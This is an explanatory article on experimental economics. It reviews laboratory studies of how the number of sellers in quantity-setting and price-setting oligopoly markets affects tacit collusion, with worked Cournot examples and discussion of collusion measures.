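# How the number of firms affects tacit collusion in laboratory markets

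## Markets with few sellers and how experiments measure collusion

Tacit collusion happens when rival firms hold back from competing, and so earn more than they otherwise would, without any communication or agreement. It is hard to study in real industries because there is no agreement to find and nobody knows exactly what price competition would have produced. Economists therefore study it in the laboratory, where volunteers act as firms for money and the experimenter, who sets the market's rules, can calculate the competitive price exactly. These experiments often find that collusion falls as the number of firms in a market rises, a pattern called the number effect.

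### The dilemma of a few sellers

A market with few sellers is called an oligopoly, from the Greek for "few sellers" (Georgantzís, 2006, *Testing Oligopoly Theory in the Lab*). Airbus and Boeing share the market for large airliners, and Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony share the one for game consoles. A single firm among thousands cannot move the price, but when there are only two or three firms, each one's profit depends on what the others do, and the firms know this.

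Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 24.75 units, the price is 50.5 and each earns about 1,225, which is the highest combined profit possible. But a firm that expects its rival to sell 24.75 units can earn more by selling 37.125. The price then falls to about 38, and that firm earns about 1,378 while its rival earns about 919. The rival has the same incentive to sell more. If each keeps adjusting until neither can gain by changing its output alone, both sell 33 units at a price of 34 and earn 1,089, which is less than if both had sold 24.75.

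This is a Cournot market, named after the French economist who analysed it in 1838. Firms choose quantities, and total output sets the price. In a Bertrand market, after Bertrand's work of 1883, firms choose prices and buyers go to the cheapest seller. The temptation to break from collusion is much stronger there. If both firms charge 50.5, they split a profit of 2,450, but a firm that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of it. Many experimenters weaken this temptation by making the products slightly different, so that the firm with the higher price loses only some of its buyers.

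### Three benchmarks

Experimenters judge a market against three outcomes, and the example includes the first two. The collusive outcome maximises the firms' joint profit. In the Nash outcome, each firm's choice is its best reply to the others' choices in a single round. In the competitive or Walrasian outcome, price equals marginal cost, here 1. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, describe the competitive outcome as the one firms reach when each tries to maximise its lead over the others instead of its own profit.

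With *n* identical firms and total output Q, joint profit is (99 − Q) × Q, which is largest at Q = 49.5. Price equals cost at Q = 99. Neither of these totals depends on the number of firms, but the Nash total does. A firm's best reply is to sell half of what remains after subtracting its rivals' output from 99. When all *n* firms do this, each sells 99/(n + 1), for a total of 99n/(n + 1).

| Firms | Collusive output | Nash output | Competitive output | Price at Nash | Joint Nash profit, as share of collusive profit |
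|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5 | 66 | 99 | 34 | 89% |
| 3 | 49.5 | 74.25 | 99 | 25.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 49.5 | 79.2 | 99 | 20.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 49.5 | 82.5 | 99 | 17.5 | 56% |
| 6 | 49.5 | 84.9 | 99 | 15.1 | 49% |

Prices fall as firms enter even if their willingness to collude stays the same. When each firm plays its Nash quantity, the price is 34 with two firms and 20.8 with four. The number effect is the additional claim that smaller groups also restrict output more relative to their own Nash outcome, so an experiment has to separate this effect from the fall in the Nash price.

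In a Bertrand market with identical products, the Nash outcome stays the same as the number of firms rises above two. Firms have a reason to undercut any price above cost, so two firms are enough to push the price down to cost, and the Nash and competitive outcomes coincide.

### Why the future matters

Firms have no incentive to restrict output to the collusive level in a single round, but repetition can give them one. If the two Cournot firms meet repeatedly, each can follow a rule called grim trigger, selling the collusive quantity until someone departs from it and the Nash quantity in every round after that. A firm that departs then earns an extra 153 once, but earns 136 less in every later round than it would have by colluding.

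Whether cheating is profitable depends on how much weight later rounds carry. The discount factor, usually written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit due in the next round. Profit two rounds away is weighted by δ², profit three rounds away by δ³, and so on, so losing 136 in every later round is equivalent to losing 136 × δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.9 that loss is about 1,225, and cheating is clearly unprofitable. At δ = 0.5 it is 136, and cheating is barely profitable. In this market, cheating stops being profitable when δ is slightly above one half. Economists call this threshold the critical discount factor, and it changes with the number of firms.

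A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, so hardly any participants discount later earnings. Experimenters can reproduce the effect of discounting by ending the game at random. If the computer stops the game after each round with probability 0.1, the next round's profit arrives with probability 0.9, the one after that with probability 0.81, and so on. Expected earnings are then the sum above with 0.9 in place of δ. A participant who cares about expected earnings faces the same choice as a firm that lives forever and has a discount factor of 0.9, although the game lasts only ten rounds on average.

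A random end also removes the known last round, from which collusion unravels in theory. If everyone knows that round 20 is final, no one can punish cheating afterwards, so both firms play Nash in round 20. Nothing done in round 19 can then affect round 20, so they play Nash in round 19 as well, and so on back to round 1. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, describe this result but add that real participants manage some cooperation even when they know the end. Perhaps for that reason, many oligopoly experiments fix the number of rounds. Hanaki and Masiliūnas say that no collusive equilibrium exists in their own 20-round game. Other experiments keep the length secret, which is looser than a random end because participants have to guess the odds that play will continue. In much of the evidence, then, the discount factor roughly indicates how strong the incentive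 to collude is, but does not strictly predict what rational players would do.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

Grim trigger depends on both firms knowing that they are playing it. Game theory results known as folk theorems show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain the monopoly outcome as an equilibrium. But competing in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between, and the theorems don't explain how firms would settle on the monopoly outcome.

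*Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) separates starting a collusive arrangement from running it. Economists call collusion explicit if firms communicate or pay each other at either stage, as a cartel does, and tacit if they manage both stages without doing so. Lawyers seem to draw the line elsewhere, and would probably say that firms had a "tacit agreement" if they talked once to set things up and afterwards only watched each other's prices. The distinction matters legally because cartels are illegal in most countries, while tacit collusion involves no identifiable illegal act to prosecute.

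Green and colleagues doubt that firms can often start colluding without communicating. Their exception is a pair of petrol stations that see each other's prices and can change their own at once, so either can immediately match a price cut. A laboratory market with two participants and full information about past choices is much more like the petrol stations than like most industries, so collusion in laboratory duopolies may not generalize to those industries.

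Laboratory experiments can separate tacit from explicit collusion by controlling whether participants can talk to each other. Participants who cannot talk can signal their intentions only through the prices or quantities they choose. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compares prices in Bertrand markets of various sizes with and without the chance to talk.

### What happens in a session

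In his doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, Horstmann (2016) describes his procedure in unusual detail. His 240 participants were students of economic subjects. Each drew a random seat where they could not see or speak to anyone else, read printed instructions while a recording played them aloud, and then had to pass a computerised comprehension test. They wore ear protectors so that other people's mouse clicks could not influence them. In the rounds-based version of the game, they chose a price or a quantity 60 times and saw every competitor's choice and profit after each round. After about an hour they collected their accumulated profits in cash, €16.85 on average.

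Other experiments follow much the same design but differ in the details. Hanaki and Masiliūnas followed the usual practice of writing instructions in neutral language, since words like "cartel" or "cheating" would hint at how participants ought to behave. Their participants had 30 seconds per round and could use a payoff table or a profit calculator, which showed what they would earn for a given quantity of their own and a given average quantity for their rivals. Games commonly last 20 to 100 rounds, though the experiments that Horstmann surveys range from 10 to 220.

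Many of these experiments' results depend on fixed matching, which means that the same participants stay together as one market for the whole game. Without it, participants have no shared history and cannot reward or punish each other, so there is little to sustain the kind of collusion described above. Some experimenters reshuffle the groups after each round for this reason, when they want to see how practised participants behave in a single round. Fixed matching also leaves fewer independent observations. Participants in the same market react to each other's choices, so each market counts as one observation. Sixty students in groups of four give 15 observations, and many conditions in this literature have six.

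The second is the scale of the payments. In the worked example, a firm at the Nash outcome earns 1,089 in a market of two and 392 in a market of four. Without an adjustment, subjects in the larger market would be paid less, which might explain any difference in behaviour. Experimenters usually adjust the exchange rate into cash, or the profit function, so that Nash play earns the same in every market size. The gains from colluding and from cheating still differ between market sizes.

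### Scoring a market

The same total output can be above the Nash level with two firms and below it with five, so comparing markets of different sizes requires a common measure. The simplest is the output ratio *r*, actual total output divided by Nash output, which *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) used for Cournot markets. A value below 1 indicates restraint, and a value above 1 indicates tougher competition than Nash.

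Values of *r* are hard to compare across markets because the range of *r* depends on the number of firms. Full collusion gives 49.5/66 = 0.75 in the example with two firms, but 0.6 with five. An *r* of 0.9 is therefore two-fifths of the way from Nash to full collusion with two firms, but only a quarter of the way with five. When price falls to cost, *r* is 1.5 for two firms and 1.17 for six, although buyers pay the same price in both cases. Engel (2007), in *How Much Collusion?*, objected that *r* changes with arbitrary changes in the Nash quantity, and Horstmann objected that it leaves out the collusive quantity.

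The alternative is a collusion index, which uses two benchmarks:

index = (actual − Nash) / (collusive − Nash)

Collusion can be measured with the index (actual − Nash)/(collusive − Nash), where the terms can be prices, outputs or profits. The index is 0 for Nash play and 1 for full collusion. For example, if two firms sell 59.4 units in total, and the Nash and collusive totals are 66 and 49.5, the index is (59.4 − 66)/(49.5 − 66) = 0.4. Five firms selling 74.25 units have the same ratio of actual to Nash output, *r* = 0.9, but their index is 0.25.

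An index score below zero means that a market sells more than the Nash quantity, so the higher of two negative scores doesn't show collusion. Suppose two firms sell 72.6 units in total and four firms sell 83.16. Their ratios are 1.1 and 1.05, and their index scores are −0.4 and −0.13. Both measures rank the market of four as more collusive, but it only exceeds its Nash quantity by less. In Horstmann's table of earlier experiments, 14 of the 18 sets of Cournot markets score below zero on the price version of the index. Averages can also mislead. If one duopoly colludes fully (index 1) and another sells 82.5 units (index −1), their average score is zero, the same as for two duopolies that both play Nash.

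Setting zero at the competitive outcome instead of the Nash outcome avoids the negative scores. Engel does this by normalising results by the span between the competitive and collusive outcomes. For a Cournot market, this brings back the first problem, because plain Nash play now scores 0.67 with two firms, 0.5 with three and 0.29 with six. The index therefore falls with each added firm even if nobody colludes. It is better suited to measuring how far buyers are from a competitive price, which is a regulator's concern, than to measuring firms' restraint. The choice of zero point can also reverse a finding. Suetens and Potters, measuring from Nash, found more collusion in Bertrand markets than in Cournot markets. Horstmann got the same ranking when measuring from Nash and the opposite ranking when measuring from the competitive outcome.

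The choice between prices and profits matters less, but it changes the size of the scores. Joint profit is nearly flat around its peak, so a market gets most of the gain from collusion well before it reaches the collusive output. The two firms that score 0.4 on output score 0.64 on profit. Profit drops faster the further output rises, so two firms that drive the price down to cost score −2 on output and −8 on profit.

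## Quantity-setting experiments with two to five sellers

In 1933, long before anyone tested the idea in a laboratory, the economist Edward Chamberlin argued that small groups of sellers tend to maximise their joint profit, while large groups compete. Reinhard Selten (1973) put numbers on this distinction in the title of his paper, *A simple model of imperfect competition, where 4 are few and 6 are many*.

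### Selten's model of binding quotas

Selten wanted to derive Chamberlin's claim instead of assuming it. His firms are identical Cournot firms like those in the worked example, but they get one chance to form a cartel before they choose quantities. First, each firm decides whether to bargain, without knowing what the others have decided. Next, each participant proposes quotas that cap the output of every member of some group. If all the members of that group propose the same quotas, they form a cartel bound by those quotas. Finally, all the firms choose their quantities.

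Agreements in Selten's model are binding, so firms cannot cheat on them, which is the problem that makes collusion hard in a laboratory market. A firm in the model can profit at the cartel's expense only by never joining it.

In the worked example, the highest possible joint profit is about 2,450, which the firms share equally if they all join the cartel. If one firm stays out, the others do best by selling 49.5 units between them, and the outsider's best reply is to sell 24.75. The price is then 25.75 and the outsider earns about 613, however many firms are in the cartel.

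| Firms | Profit of each if all join | Profit of a lone outsider | Profit of each at Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 817 | 613 | 613 |
| 4 | 613 | 613 | 392 |
| 5 | 490 | 613 | 272 |
| 6 | 408 | 613 | 200 |

With three firms, each firm earns more by joining the cartel. With four, each earns the same whether or not it joins, so full membership is still an equilibrium. With five, each earns more by staying out while the other four restrict their output.

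The result for five firms depends on Selten's further assumption that identical firms behave identically, which rules out an outcome where firms one to four join and firm five stays out. Each firm instead joins with the same probability, 0.53. All five join 4% of the time. Exactly four join 18% of the time, and each of them earns 306, more than the Nash profit of 272. If only three join, they earn 272 each, the same as the Nash profit. The probability of a cartel that raises its members' profits is therefore 22% with five firms, compared with 100% with two, three or four firms and about 1% with six.

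Without the symmetry requirement, the drop would be much less abrupt. A cartel of four with one outsider is also an equilibrium, and even its lowest-earning members earn slightly more than the 298 that firms earn on average when they all randomise. Selten called these partial cartels "quite attractive" apart from their lack of symmetry, but he thought firms would probably fail to settle on one, because no firm has more reason than any other to accept the less profitable role. The claim that six are many depends on this guess, which is plausible for firms that cannot agree beforehand on who does what. Selten also expected the dividing line between few and many to move if cost and demand took a different form.

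Selten's model is about explicit collusion with perfect enforcement, and collusion fails in it when firms won't enter an unbreakable contract. Participants in most quantity experiments can't talk or sign anything, so when they fail to collude, it is for a different reason. Later experiments also found a change of behaviour somewhere between two and five firms, but this did not confirm his mechanism. Later experimenters took from him the question of where the line between few and many firms falls.

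### Pairs and trios in Fouraker and Siegel's experiments

The economist Lawrence Fouraker and the psychologist Sidney Siegel reported the first experiments to compare market sizes in their 1963 book *Bargaining Behavior*, ten years before Selten published. *Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games* (Gates and Westcott, 1981) describes the quantity-setting treatments in detail and reanalyses the data.

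Each participant chose a whole number of units from 8 to 32, without communicating with the others or seeing their choices first. A participant's profit in cents was 0.04 × own output × (60 − total output). Total output is therefore 30 under collusion, 60 under competition, and, in the Nash equilibrium, 40 for a pair (20 each) or 45 for a trio (15 each). Play lasted 25 rounds, and the first three were unpaid practice.

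Fouraker and Siegel varied both the number of sellers in a market and what the sellers knew. Under complete information, the printed profit table listed a participant's own profit and the rivals' profit for each combination of outputs. Under incomplete information, it left out the rivals' profit. Sixteen pairs and 11 trios played under each condition, and each of the 130 participants played in only one group.

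Among pairs with incomplete information, 14 of the 16 totals in round 24 supported the Nash outcome. Pairs with complete information showed no significant preference for the collusive, Nash or competitive outcome, and their results were scattered across the whole range. The contrast was weaker among trios, which showed some preference for Nash with incomplete information and no clear preference with complete information. Hanaki and Masiliūnas summarize the results as showing slightly more collusion with two firms than with three.

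This is weak evidence that the number of sellers affects collusion. What participants knew about their rivals' profits mattered at least as much as whether they had one rival or two. Gates and Westcott suggest this is because a participant who sees only their own profits can do little except choose the best reply to the rival's last output. When both sellers in a pair do this, it leads to the Nash outcome. A participant who also knows the rival's profits has other options, including cooperation and spite.

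Gates and Westcott also asked whether participants learned to discipline each other. They looked for pairs of outputs at which neither firm could safely make a small change to raise its own profit, because the other could respond by adjusting its output to restore its own profit and leave the first firm worse off than before. Random choices would have fallen outside this set of outputs 41% of the time. Pairs of participants with complete information chose outputs outside it about 15% of the time over the whole game, and less often later than at the start.

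From about the 12th round, trios with complete information showed some tendency towards outputs at which every firm could be disciplined. Trios with incomplete information showed none, and Gates and Westcott suggest that those participants were less able to discipline a rival, or to notice when a rival was disciplining them. The evidence is suggestive at best. These outputs include the collusive, Nash and competitive outcomes, so a market can reach them without any firm restraining its output. The main alternative Gates and Westcott test against is random choice, which they call implausible.

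### Four firms in the worked example's market

Fouraker and Siegel also noticed that total output varied more in trios than in pairs, which they attributed to firms choosing the best reply to their rivals' last outputs. In 1960 the economist R. D. Theocharis had shown that if all firms do this, a linear Cournot market settles down with two firms, oscillates forever with three, and swings ever more widely with four or more. If four firms in the worked example each sell 10 units, each one's best reply to its rivals' 30 units is 34.5, so the next round's total is 138 and the price is zero. Each firm then sells nothing, and in the round after that each sells the monopoly quantity.

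If people behaved like this, larger markets would look uncollusive merely because they were chaotic. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) tested this in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin that used the same market as the worked example. Twelve groups of four played 40 rounds. In half of the groups, participants could change their output every round. In the other half, each participant had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their previous output, which in theory should stabilize the market.

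Output did not explode in either version. Over the last 20 rounds, average total output was 83.98 in the first version and 82.56 in the second, against a Nash output of 79.2, so *r* was 1.06 and 1.04. Collusion was almost entirely absent, with total output at or below the collusive level of 49.5 in only two of 480 market rounds.

The profit calculator given to participants may have discouraged collusion. It had a button that displayed the most profitable quantity for any given output of the other firms, and participants used the calculator in two rounds out of three on average. Huck and colleagues included the button to give best replies the best chance. It was also a constant reminder of how much a firm could gain by departing from a low output, and no matching button showed the best output for the group. But the button can't fully explain the result, because four firms that all followed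 it until their outputs settled would have sold 79.2 units in total, and these firms sold more.

### The uniform design of 2004

Huck and the same two colleagues included two entries from those Berlin markets in their survey of the field, *Two are few and four are many*. In the earlier studies they reviewed, *r* averaged 0.936 with two firms, 1.03 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.05 with five. On average, only the duopolies restricted output, and adding a fourth firm to three made no difference.

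A survey like this can't settle what causes the pattern. Fouraker and Siegel found that changing the information participants receive can move a market's output as much as changing the number of firms. If the duopoly studies happened to differ from the others in length, information or demand, the averages would differ between market sizes for reasons unrelated to the number of firms. So Huck and colleagues ran a new experiment that varied the number of firms but kept the frame the same. Eighty-four participants formed six markets each of two, three, four and five firms, and every market lasted 25 rounds.

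The table below shows their results for rounds 17 to 25, by which point participants had had time to learn, alongside the averages from the review. The last two columns give the limits of *r* in the worked example.

| Firms | *r* in earlier studies | *r* in the new experiment | *r* at full collusion | *r* when price equals cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
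| 4 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The ratio rises with every added firm. On the scale of the last two columns, duopolies are about a third of the way from Nash to full collusion, and five-firm markets are about a third of the way from Nash to a price equal to cost. Markets with three or four firms are within a tenth of the distance on either side of Nash.

If the firms in the worked example behaved as these participants did, the price would fall from about 40 with two firms to about 12 with five. Roughly two-fifths of that fall comes from the change in *r*, and the rest would happen even if all firms chose their Nash equilibrium quantities.

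The difficulty of colluding does not fully explain the results for four and five firms, unlike the duopoly result. That difficulty could raise *r* to 1 but no further. In the new experiment *r* exceeded 1, and Huck and colleagues report that some of the larger markets came close to the competitive outcome. Participants in those markets earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium.

### How much the 2004 result supports

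Huck and colleagues classified each market individually and counted only two of the six duopolies as collusive, although the paper's title suggests that pairs of firms collude. They classified the other four duopolies as Nash and none of the 18 larger markets as collusive.

An average *r* of 0.91 could mean that the typical duopoly restricts output a little, or that a few pairs restrict it a lot. For example, two fully collusive duopolies at 0.75 and four exact Nash duopolies at 1 would average 0.92. If the second is true, having only two firms makes collusion possible but not normal, and the number of firms affects how often markets collude more than how strongly the typical market does.

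Six markets per size is also a small sample. If the number of firms made no difference and two of the 24 markets happened to collude, both would be duopolies about 5% of the time. Among only the six duopolies and the six four-firm markets, the chance is 23%. The classification is therefore weak evidence that duopolies collude more often than four-firm markets, and the steady rise in average *r* is stronger evidence than the classification.

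None of the 18 markets with three, four or five firms was collusive. If a quarter of all four-firm markets were collusive, an experimenter who ran six would still see none 18% of the time. If the same rate held for all three sizes, the chance of seeing none in 18 markets would be below 1%, so a rate that high is very unlikely. A rate of one in ten can't be ruled out, because 18 markets would then show no collusion about 15% of the time. Huck and colleagues call markets of four or five firms "never collusive", but that phrase describes only the markets they ran.

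"Two Are Few and Four Are Many" is cautious about where collusion ends and disclaims any universal threshold. Its evidence is least settled for markets with three firms. In the earlier studies, output in three-firm and four-firm markets was slightly above the Nash level, while in the new experiment three-firm output was slightly below it. The paper's summary that three firms "tend to produce outputs at the Nash level" fits both results.

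### Later quantity experiments

Other experimenters have since found the same direction, according to the short survey by Hanaki and Masiliūnas:

- Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the difference between duopolies and larger markets in their baseline treatments, where participants had no means of punishing each other.
- Waichman and others (2014) found collusion more often with two firms than with three when participants could not communicate, though the difference was not significant among the managers in their sample.
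- Fonseca and others (2018) found that output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two, in markets without communication.

The Fonseca result covers larger markets than the 2004 design and shows a difference between four firms and six. Perhaps the effect of the number of firms is gradual and continues past the market sizes most experimenters have tried, with "few" and "many" as labels for the two ends of a range.

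Twenty-five rounds may be too few for participants to discover that restricting output is profitable, especially in larger groups. If so, the effect of the number of firms might only be due to larger groups learning more slowly. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested this by running markets for 1,200 rounds. In an earlier experiment of that length, output was competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds, as usual, and then slowly became more collusive. Oechssler and colleagues found the same drift with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the Nash level.

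Oechssler was also one of the three economists behind the 2004 experiment, so the later experiment is not an independent check, although its design gave four firms ample opportunity to collude and contradict his earlier result. If pairs keep moving towards collusion for hundreds of rounds, the 25-round experiment, in which two of six duopolies colluded, probably understates how often pairs end up colluding, and the gap between two firms and four widens with time.

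## Price-setting experiments with two, three and four sellers

Firms in a Cournot market still make money when they fail to collude. In theory, firms that sell identical goods and compete on price don't, because undercutting drives the price down to cost whether there are two firms or ten. Price competition is therefore a harder test of tacit collusion than Cournot competition. It is also a cleaner test in one respect, because the Nash price stays the same when a third seller enters, so a lower Nash price can't explain a lower market price.

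### Fixed groups in the 1960s

Fouraker and Siegel's 1963 book also covers price-setting markets, in which the same two or three participants faced each other round after round. *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000) reports that the pairs cooperated more than the trios. Fouraker and Siegel also saw some participants post high prices, apparently to invite their rivals to do the same.

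Dolbear, Lave and colleagues (1968), in *Collusion in Oligopoly*, varied the number of sellers and the information they had. They used differentiated goods, which weaken the temptation to undercut. The drawback of such goods is that the Nash price usually falls as sellers enter, as it does in a Cournot market. Reviewing later experiments, Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional authority and collusion*, conclude that collusion breaks down once a market has three or more firms.

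With fixed matching, participants gain experience with the game and a shared history at the same time, so high prices among pairs could come from either.

### A bidding game with changing rivals

Dufwenberg and Gneezy tried to separate the effects of experience and shared history by changing each participant's rivals every round. Their game is a simplified Bertrand market in which each seller writes down a whole number from 2 to 100. The seller with the lowest number earns that many points, and the others earn nothing. Sellers who tie for lowest share the points equally.

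The only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 2. A bid of 100 wins only when every rival also bids 100, and in that case a bid of 99 would have won the whole market. Once everyone has ruled out 100, they can rule out 99 by the same argument, then 98, and so on down to 3. Two sellers who follow this reasoning earn 1 point each per round, but they would earn 50 each if both bid 100. Dufwenberg and Gneezy left out bids of 0 and 1, which would have created additional equilibria, because they wanted to give the Bertrand prediction its best chance.

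Each main session had 12 students and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the students wrote their bids on numbered coupons and put them in a box, and an assistant drew the coupons at random to form markets of two, three or four. The bids and matchings were then posted on a blackboard where everyone could see them. There were two sessions for each market size, and two more in which pairs were drawn from 24 students. A hundred points were worth 5 Dutch guilders, or about $3.

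The table below gives the average winning bid, which is the price buyers would pay, for the two sessions of each kind.

| Sellers per market | Students in the room | Winning bid, round 1 | Winning bid, round 10 | Points per student over ten rounds | Points if everyone always bid 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 | 138 | 500 |
| 3 | 12 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 | 43 | 333 |
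| 4 | 12 | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 | 48 | 250 |
| 2 | 24 | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 | 74 | 500 |

Dufwenberg and Gneezy found no significant difference in first-round bids between any two of the six twelve-student sessions, whether students faced one, two or three rivals. Differences emerged as the students gained experience. By round 10, pairs scored about 0.36 on the collusion index, trios about 0.02 and groups of four almost exactly zero, so nearly all of the drop came with the third seller.

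The ranking by profit is less tidy, because students in groups of four earned slightly more than students in trios, even though they shared each market among more people. But each kind of market had only two sessions, and the students in a room all reacted to the same blackboard, so the 120 participants provide far fewer than 120 independent observations.

Dufwenberg and Gneezy printed every bid from one two-seller session and from a four-seller session in which some students tried to raise prices. The average winning bids were:

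| Round | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 35.1 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 33.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 37.8 | 2.4 |

Prices in the two-seller markets fell for six rounds, much as theory would suggest. In round 6 one student bid 100 and lost. In round 7 two students bid 100, and the draw put them in the same market, where they split the 100 points. The other winning bids in that round averaged 13.5. In round 8 four of the twelve students bid 80 or more, and one of them won with a bid of 80. By round 10 the winning bids ranged from 19 to 60.

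The students in the four-seller session tried harder to keep prices high but had less success. In round 5, half of them bid 100, yet the average winning bid was 16.7. If six of twelve people bid 100, there is a 23% chance that two people drawn at random both bid 100, but only a 3% chance that four people drawn at random all did. The lowest bid sets the price, so the same willingness to bid high has much less effect in a market with more sellers. After round 6 the students seem to have given up, and the price fell to its floor.

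### Whether the pairs were colluding

Sellers in the two-seller markets earned well above the competitive level without communicating, which fits the definition of tacit collusion. The usual explanation, that firms hold back because a rival would punish them later, is hard to apply here. Each student had only a one in eleven chance of meeting the same rival in the next round, so nobody could follow a strategy like grim trigger against a particular person.

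Dufwenberg and Gneezy saw a possible flaw in their design. The twelve students in a session could all see the blackboard, so they were playing one long game with each other, and a student might bid high to discourage a price war in the whole room. That motive should be weaker in a larger room, so they added the sessions with 24 students. Prices there again fell almost to the equilibrium and then climbed, and Dufwenberg and Gneezy conclude that the result is robust. However, final prices were about 40% lower than in the smaller rooms, so room size may have mattered. Bids in the larger rooms were already lower in round 1, so those sessions may instead have drawn more competitive students.

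The high prices can be explained without any mutual restraint. Suppose each rival has a small probability ε of being a "noise bidder" who always bids 100, while every other rival bids 2. A seller who also bids 2 will usually share 2 points. A seller who bids 99 earns 99 points if all the rivals are noise bidders and nothing otherwise. With one rival and ε = 0.05, bidding 99 earns 4.95 points on average and bidding 2 earns 1.05. With two rivals, both are noise bidders in only one of every 400 markets on average, so bidding 99 earns about 0.25 and bidding 2 earns about 0.70.

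In this calculation, a bid of 99 beats a bid of 2 when ε is above about 1% with two sellers, 9% with three and 18% with four. One student in the four-seller session did bid 100 in each of the last seven rounds. Dufwenberg and Gneezy offer the calculation only as an illustration, and it explains why a pair won't settle at 2 but does not predict a price of 37.

If sellers bid high only because a rival might be careless, the pairs weren't colluding. But in one two-seller session, bids rose after two students bid 100 and split the prize, which looks more like others accepting an invitation to bid high. In the other two-seller session, one student bid 2 in all ten rounds, yet nobody seems to have retaliated, and the next-lowest bid in the last round was 38. The students probably kept bidding high because undercutters were rare and each could reduce only one other student's earnings per round.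 The experiment shows that two sellers can keep prices far from the competitive level without a shared history, but not how much a shared history would raise prices.

### A market where more sellers should mean higher prices

Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, ran the same market with fixed and with random matching to test the effect of a shared history. Orzen also chose a market where single-round theory predicts that four sellers will charge more than two, so any collusion between paired sellers would work against that prediction.

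Models with this odd property often assume two kinds of buyers. Suppose half the buyers are loyal, split equally among the sellers, and the other half are shoppers who buy from the cheapest seller. Costs are zero and nobody will pay more than 100. A seller can charge 100 and sell only to its loyal buyers, or cut its price to compete for the shoppers. No single price is stable, because if all the sellers charged it, one of them could gain by undercutting slightly or by raising its price to 100. In equilibrium the sellers choose prices at random, with probabilities that give every price they might pick the same expected profit.

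A seller with three rivals is less likely to be the cheapest than a seller with one, so it has less reason to cut its price, and high prices become more common. In this example the average posted price is about 55 with two sellers and 65 with four. The sellers' total earnings are the same in both cases. With four sellers, loyal buyers pay more, but shoppers pay about 35 instead of 45 because they buy at the lowest of four prices rather than two.

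Under random matching, Orzen's participants posted higher prices in groups of four than in pairs, as the theory predicted. In *Concentration and Competition* (2005), the working paper that preceded the article, Orzen notes that earlier laboratory support for the prediction had also come from random matching. Under fixed matching, prices in the four-seller markets hardly changed, but pairs charged substantially more. The predicted difference disappeared, and towards the end of the game pairs charged more than groups of four.

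Orzen's experiment provides better evidence of tacit collusion than the bidding game does. Its two conditions differed only in whether sellers could build a shared history, and pairs used that chance while groups of four did not. Rematched pairs stayed well above the equilibrium in the bidding game but close to it in Orzen's market, which may be due to where the equilibrium lies. In the bidding game it is the lowest bid allowed, so any mistake or trial of a higher bid raises the average. In Orzen's market it is a spread of prices, so sellers can miss it in either direction and their errors partly cancel out.

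### Rising costs and the price of 24

Undercutting is less attractive when each extra unit costs a firm more to make than the last. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit, making *q* units costs a firm *q*², and the firm with the lowest price has to serve every buyer. If two firms both charge 12, each sells five units and earns 60 − 25 = 35. A firm that cuts its price slightly has to make all ten units at a cost of 100, and earns just under 20. A firm that raises its price sells nothing. So 12 is an equilibrium price, as is every other price from 5 to 15. With four firms, the range is 2.5 to 12.5.

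Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, ran repeated price-setting markets with two, three or four identical firms whose marginal costs rose with output. Average prices fell as the number of firms rose, but they stayed well above the competitive level even with four firms. In the markets with three or four firms, the most common price was 24, which standard equilibrium theory does not specifically predict.

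Abbink and Brandts thought prices might settle at 24 because participants copied whichever firm had done best, or because the number stood out as an obvious choice. They ran three new treatments to compare these explanations and found evidence of both, with imitation dominating in large markets that lasted a long time. Their imitation model also predicts that prices will eventually fall to the competitive level, so they would stay at 24 for a long time but not permanently.

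The lower prices in larger markets may not mean less collusion. Abbink and Brandts's earlier working paper, *24*, attributed them to "less collusion with more firms", but the phrase is missing from the published abstract. In the example above, the whole range of equilibrium prices moves down when firms enter, so average prices could fall even if firms coordinated just as well as before. And when dozens of prices may be equilibria, there is no single Nash price from which to measure restraint. The experiment does show that prices need not end up near cost with three or four price-setting sellers. Whether they do depends on how much a firm gains by taking the whole market.

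### Posted prices over a long game

Many price experiments use a posted-offer market, in which sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices and buyers then choose among them. Isaac and Reynolds's 2002 chapter on such experiments, *Two or four firms: does it matter?*, examines the effect of market size. Douglas Davis asked whether the answer changes when the game lasts much longer than usual. If sellers gradually learn to collude through repetition, larger markets might eventually become as collusive as pairs.

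*Pure Numbers Effects, Market Power, and Tacit Collusion in Posted Offer Markets* (Davis, 2006) reports a main comparison in which no seller could profit by raising its price alone. Markets with three or four sellers stayed competitive throughout, and even the duopolies were often competitive. These results fit the 1,200-round quantity experiments, in which four firms never became permanently collusive, but they fit less well with the idea that pairs reliably learn to collude if they have enough time.

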